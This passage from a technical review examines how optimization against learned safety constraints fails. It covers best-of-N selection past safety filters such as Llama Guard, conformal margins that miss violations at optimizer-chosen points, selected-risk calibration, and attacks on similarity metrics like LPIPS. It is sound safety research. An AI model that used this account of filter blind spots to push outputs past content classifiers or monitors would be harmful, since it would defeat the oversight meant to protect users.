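| Filter | Reward model | Draws | Unsafe picks | No safe response passed | Unsafe outscored safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | Beaver | 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% | 0% |
| Llama Guard | Beaver | 256 | 13.4% | 1.6% | 11.7% |
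| Llama Guard | Skywork | 256 | 6.8% | 1.6% | 5.3% |
| ShieldGemma | Beaver | 1 | 12.1% | 12.1% | 0% |
| ShieldGemma | Beaver | 256 | 14.8% | 1.0% | 13.8% |

More draws made it easier to find a safe response, but the share of unsafe picks rose when Beaver was the reward model. It fell with Skywork, even though the responses, the filter's decisions and the safety labels were the same. The effect of more search on safety under the same flawed filter therefore depended on the reward model.

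Beaver may score unsafe responses higher because of how it was trained. In Safe RLHF, crowdworkers judged helpfulness separately from harm, so a detailed answer to a dangerous question could count as helpful. Leaving harm to the cost model keeps the two goals separate, but the reward model will then tend to give high scores to harmful responses that the safety model misses. Wachi and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

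The increase is modest and far from the simulation's 99.96%. With ShieldGemma it is only about 2.7 points, between two rates with standard errors of 1.0 and 1.3 points. The HarmBench classifier also makes mistakes, so some of the "unsafe" picks may only be disagreements between two classifiers. The random selection rule wasn't always safer, either. With Skywork it returned unsafe responses 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for taking the best, because in this case searching for high rewards led away from unsafe responses.

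### The unit square

*Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions* (Thind, Liang and colleagues, 2026) proves that a safety margin can fail completely when engineers set it by measuring how wrong the learned constraint usually is and tightening the limit by that much.

The true constraint is $h(x)\le0$, and the learned version is $\hat h(x)\le0$. A standard method called conformal prediction adds a margin to the learned constraint. It computes the error $h-\hat h$ on a sample of random points, takes roughly the 90th percentile $\hat q$ as the margin, and requires $\hat h(x)+\hat q\le0$. For a new point from the same distribution, $h(x)$ is then at most $\hat h(x)+\hat q$ with probability at least 90%, whatever the distribution and however inaccurate the learned model.

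Now let $x=(u,v)$ be a point in the unit square, with the random points spread evenly over it. The true constraint is $u+v\le1$, so $h=u+v-1$. The learned constraint has missed $u$ entirely, so $\hat h=v-1$. The example then runs as follows:

1. The error is $h-\hat h=u$, which is uniform between 0 and 1. The 90th percentile is about 0.9, so the tightened constraint is $v\le0.1$.
2. The margin is correct. It covers every point with $u\le0.9$, which is 90% of the square.
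3. The optimizer minimizes $\beta u-v$, where $\beta$ varies from one task to the next. It always wants $v$ as large as possible, so it goes to $v=0.1$.
4. Along that edge, the learned constraint doesn't depend on $u$. If $\beta$ is positive, the optimizer picks $u=0$, and $u+v=0.1$ satisfies the true constraint. If $\beta$ is negative, it picks $u=1$, and $u+v=1.1$ violates it.

The share of violations equals the share of tasks with a negative $\beta$, which can be anything from 0% to 100%. A stricter margin doesn't change this share. At 99% coverage, the limit becomes $v\le0.01$, and the optimizer returns $(1,\,0.01)$, which still breaks the constraint. The violation shrinks from 0.1 to 0.01, which would matter where slight violations are harmless.

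Thind and colleagues prove that giving more weight to calibration points that resemble the new ones, a common way to correct for a mismatch between two distributions, doesn't work here either. When the learned constraint is what stops the optimizer, the returned point lies exactly on the constraint's boundary. If the errors have a continuous distribution and the calibration sample affects only the constant margin, then for almost every calibration sample, a random point has zero probability of lying on that boundary. Weighting random points therefore can't reproduce the distribution of the returned points.

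### From 90% to 17%

The experiments used three engineering problems with simulators that compute the true constraint: a methane reactor, a chemical plant and a city water network. Conformal margins covered 89% to 94% of random points, as intended, but barely reduced the share of returned designs that broke the true constraint. Adding the margin lowered that share from 48.8% to 48.5% for the reactor, from 36.6% to 35.2% for the plant, and from 50.7% to 48.5% for the water network.

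In a separate test on the reactor and the plant, Thind and colleagues measured coverage at the returned designs. It was below 90% in 26 of 30 runs and as low as 17%, while coverage of random points was never below 89.5%. They also checked random points about as close to the boundary as the returned designs. In nearly every run where they could find such points, the margin's coverage was 12 to 70 percentage points higher than at the returned designs. The optimizer was therefore finding the parts of the boundary where the learned constraint was wrong, so the low coverage was not simply due to general inaccuracy near the boundary. When they added a growing penalty that pulled the optimizer toward a safe point, coverage rose to 100% in 28 of the 30 runs.

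Setting the conformal level at 99% restored coverage for one type of learned model but made the designs' objective values 20% to 26% worse. For a neural network, coverage at the returned designs still fell 3 to 23 points short.

### Calibrating on what the optimizer returns

The remedy that Thind and colleagues propose is to test the constraint on the optimizer's own choices. They call the probability that a returned decision breaks the true constraint the selected risk. Their method, selected-risk calibration, works like this:

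1. Take several candidate margins, some constant and some larger where the learned model is less certain. Tune each one on a sample of tasks so that they all give up the same amount of objective value.
2. Run the optimizer on a new sample of tasks and keep the margin with the fewest violations.
3. Fix that margin, run the optimizer on 300 further tasks, and check every returned decision against the true constraint.
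4. Certify the margin if the number of violations is low enough, and otherwise refuse.

Step 3 is an ordinary sampling test, because the margin no longer changes and the tasks are new. The researchers wanted a risk of at most 12%, and at most a 5% chance of wrongly certifying any of the 40 margins in their study, so a margin could pass with up to 19 violations in 300 tasks. The proof assumes nothing about the learned model, the optimizer or the shape of the constraint.

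They then tested 30 of the margins on 200 more tasks each. The 22 certified margins had violation rates of at most 5%, and the 8 rejected ones had rates between 13% and 20%. Another experiment compared existing methods with a more elaborate margin, fitted to the errors at returned decisions, using equal budgets. The elaborate margin had no more violations than the existing method in 57 of 62 comparisons. It still violated the constraint in 42% of reactor tasks at the lowest budget, where the certification step would have rejected it.

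All of this requires checking whether a decision truly satisfies the constraint. Certifying one margin took 1,800 simulator runs, 1,500 to choose it and 300 to test it. The certificate applies only to tasks like those in the sample and to the exact optimizer tested. If the distribution of tasks changes, the risk can rise by as much as the total variation distance between the old and new distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of tasks. A better optimizer needs a new certificate because it may find violations that the old optimizer missed.

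### Learned constraints that made planners too cautious

Errors in a learned constraint don't always lead to violations. Roldan Sanchez, de las Heras Molins and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Entropy Optimization with Prioritized Constraints*, tested a planner that must steer a point across a flat area to a goal while avoiding a disk and staying inside a square. The planner samples 1,200 plans at a time, filters them by each constraint in order of priority, and generates new plans from the best of those that remain.

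With exact constraints, the planner reached the goal safely, and it did equally well with a neural network that had learned the constraints. Two tests then degraded the constraints, one by adding random noise to the distances and the other by training the network only on the half of the area to the left of the disk. In both, the planner violated no constraints but never reached the goal. In a last test, the constraints were exact but the planner's model of its own speed was off by 80%. It reached the goal but violated constraints in three of five runs.

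This is not what the theorems would lead one to expect, because the planner had something to gain from crossing the disk and drove straight through it when unconstrained. One likely reason is that the planner scores a plan by its worst step, so a single false alarm can rule out an otherwise fine plan. The network trained on half the area happened to treat unfamiliar ground as dangerous, but another network might have treated it as safe. The experiment had five runs per condition in a two-dimensional world, so it shows that over-caution is possible but doesn't establish that it is usual.

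Results were mixed on a harder task, in which the planner pushed a block past an obstacle and along a lane, first with exact information and then with a learned world model and learned constraints. When avoiding the obstacle had priority over staying in the lane, the share of time spent violating the obstacle constraint rose from 0.5% with exact information to 10.4% with the learned components. When the lane had priority, lane violations fell from 10.3% to 3.2%. Roldan Sanchez and colleagues changed the world model and the constraints together, so it is unclear which change caused these differences.

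Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026) report another encouraging result in offline reinforcement learning, where a system learns only from recorded behavior. In *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, they trained a network to estimate the worst future violation after each action. Their method met the cost limits on every benchmark task they evaluated. It uses the more pessimistic of two estimates and keeps actions close to the recorded ones, where the estimates are most reliable. This is similar to the $\chi^2$ cap, though it isn't the same bound.

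### A similarity threshold as the learned constraint

A constraint that keeps an image $x$ close to $x_0$, $d(x,x_0)\le\varepsilon$, fits the frameworks of both Wachi and colleagues and Thind and colleagues, although neither group discusses similarity metrics. The accepted set is every image within the threshold, and its unsafe part $B$ consists of the images whose differences from $x_0$ the metric misses.

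The best-of-$N$ bounds apply directly to an editor that draws $N$ candidates and returns the best one within the threshold. Their proof uses only which candidates pass, which of those are truly acceptable, and how the optimizer ranks them. The ranking doesn't have to come from a learned model, so there is no protection even if $r$ is a perfectly accurate measure of what the user wants.

That missed differences have the heavier tail is an inference, which nobody has proved for LPIPS, CLIP or any other metric. It seems likely wherever large changes raise $r$. Attack A1 on LPIPS produces the same failure, an image that passes the learned limit but breaks the true one. However, A1 follows gradients, and the theorems cover only independent draws. Wachi and colleagues suspect that a search guided by the scores would make the problem worse, but they leave the question open.

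A tighter threshold isn't guaranteed to help either. If it removes the best genuine edits but leaves high-scoring edits whose differences the metric missed, the bounds on the chance of picking an unsafe edit go up.

The $\chi^2$ cap should carry over to any editor that samples its outputs. Suppose people check random edits within the threshold and find that 1% are actually different pictures. If $\chi^2$ is held to 1, at most 11% of the returned edits can be such missed differences, no matter how many candidates the editor draws. This cap is strict, since picking the best of three accepted candidates already gives a $\chi^2$ of 0.8. The cap doesn't help with gradient descent on pixels, because the search returns one particular image, and the $\chi^2$ divergence of a single point from a continuous distribution is infinite.

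The unit square can be read as a similarity metric with a blind spot. Let $u$ and $v$ be the amounts of two kinds of change to a picture, where people notice both but the metric measures only $v$. The true limit is $u+v\le1$, but the metric enforces only $v\le1$. If an engineer measures the metric's errors on random pairs and tightens the threshold to compensate, the new threshold restricts $v$ further and still leaves $u$ free. Real metrics are less extreme, but LPIPS gives about half of its channels a weight of zero. How much an optimizer could gain from those channels alone is unknown.

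Selected-risk calibration looks more practical for images than for chemical plants, because people can check the true constraint by looking. An engineer would fix the metric, the threshold and the optimizer, run the editor on a random sample of real requests, and ask people whether each result is still close enough to the original. Certifying a risk of at most 1% with 95% confidence would take 299 requests with no failures, and certifying at most 0.1% would take 2,995. The theorem guarantees this, provided the engineer decides beforehand what counts as a failure when viewers disagree.

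Such a certificate would apply only to the optimizer and metric tested. Laidlaw and colleagues' stronger attack made more visible changes than their weaker one under the same LPIPS bound, so a threshold that passed the test with a weak search could fail it with a stronger one. Retraining the generator against the metric would also require a new test.

The method is also a poor fit for content filters, because it relies on future requests resembling the sample, and an attacker picks the requests most likely to get through. The method also works only where someone can recognize a violation after the fact. If people can't tell whether an AI system's output meets the true requirement, they can't count the failures, so the method can't certify the system.
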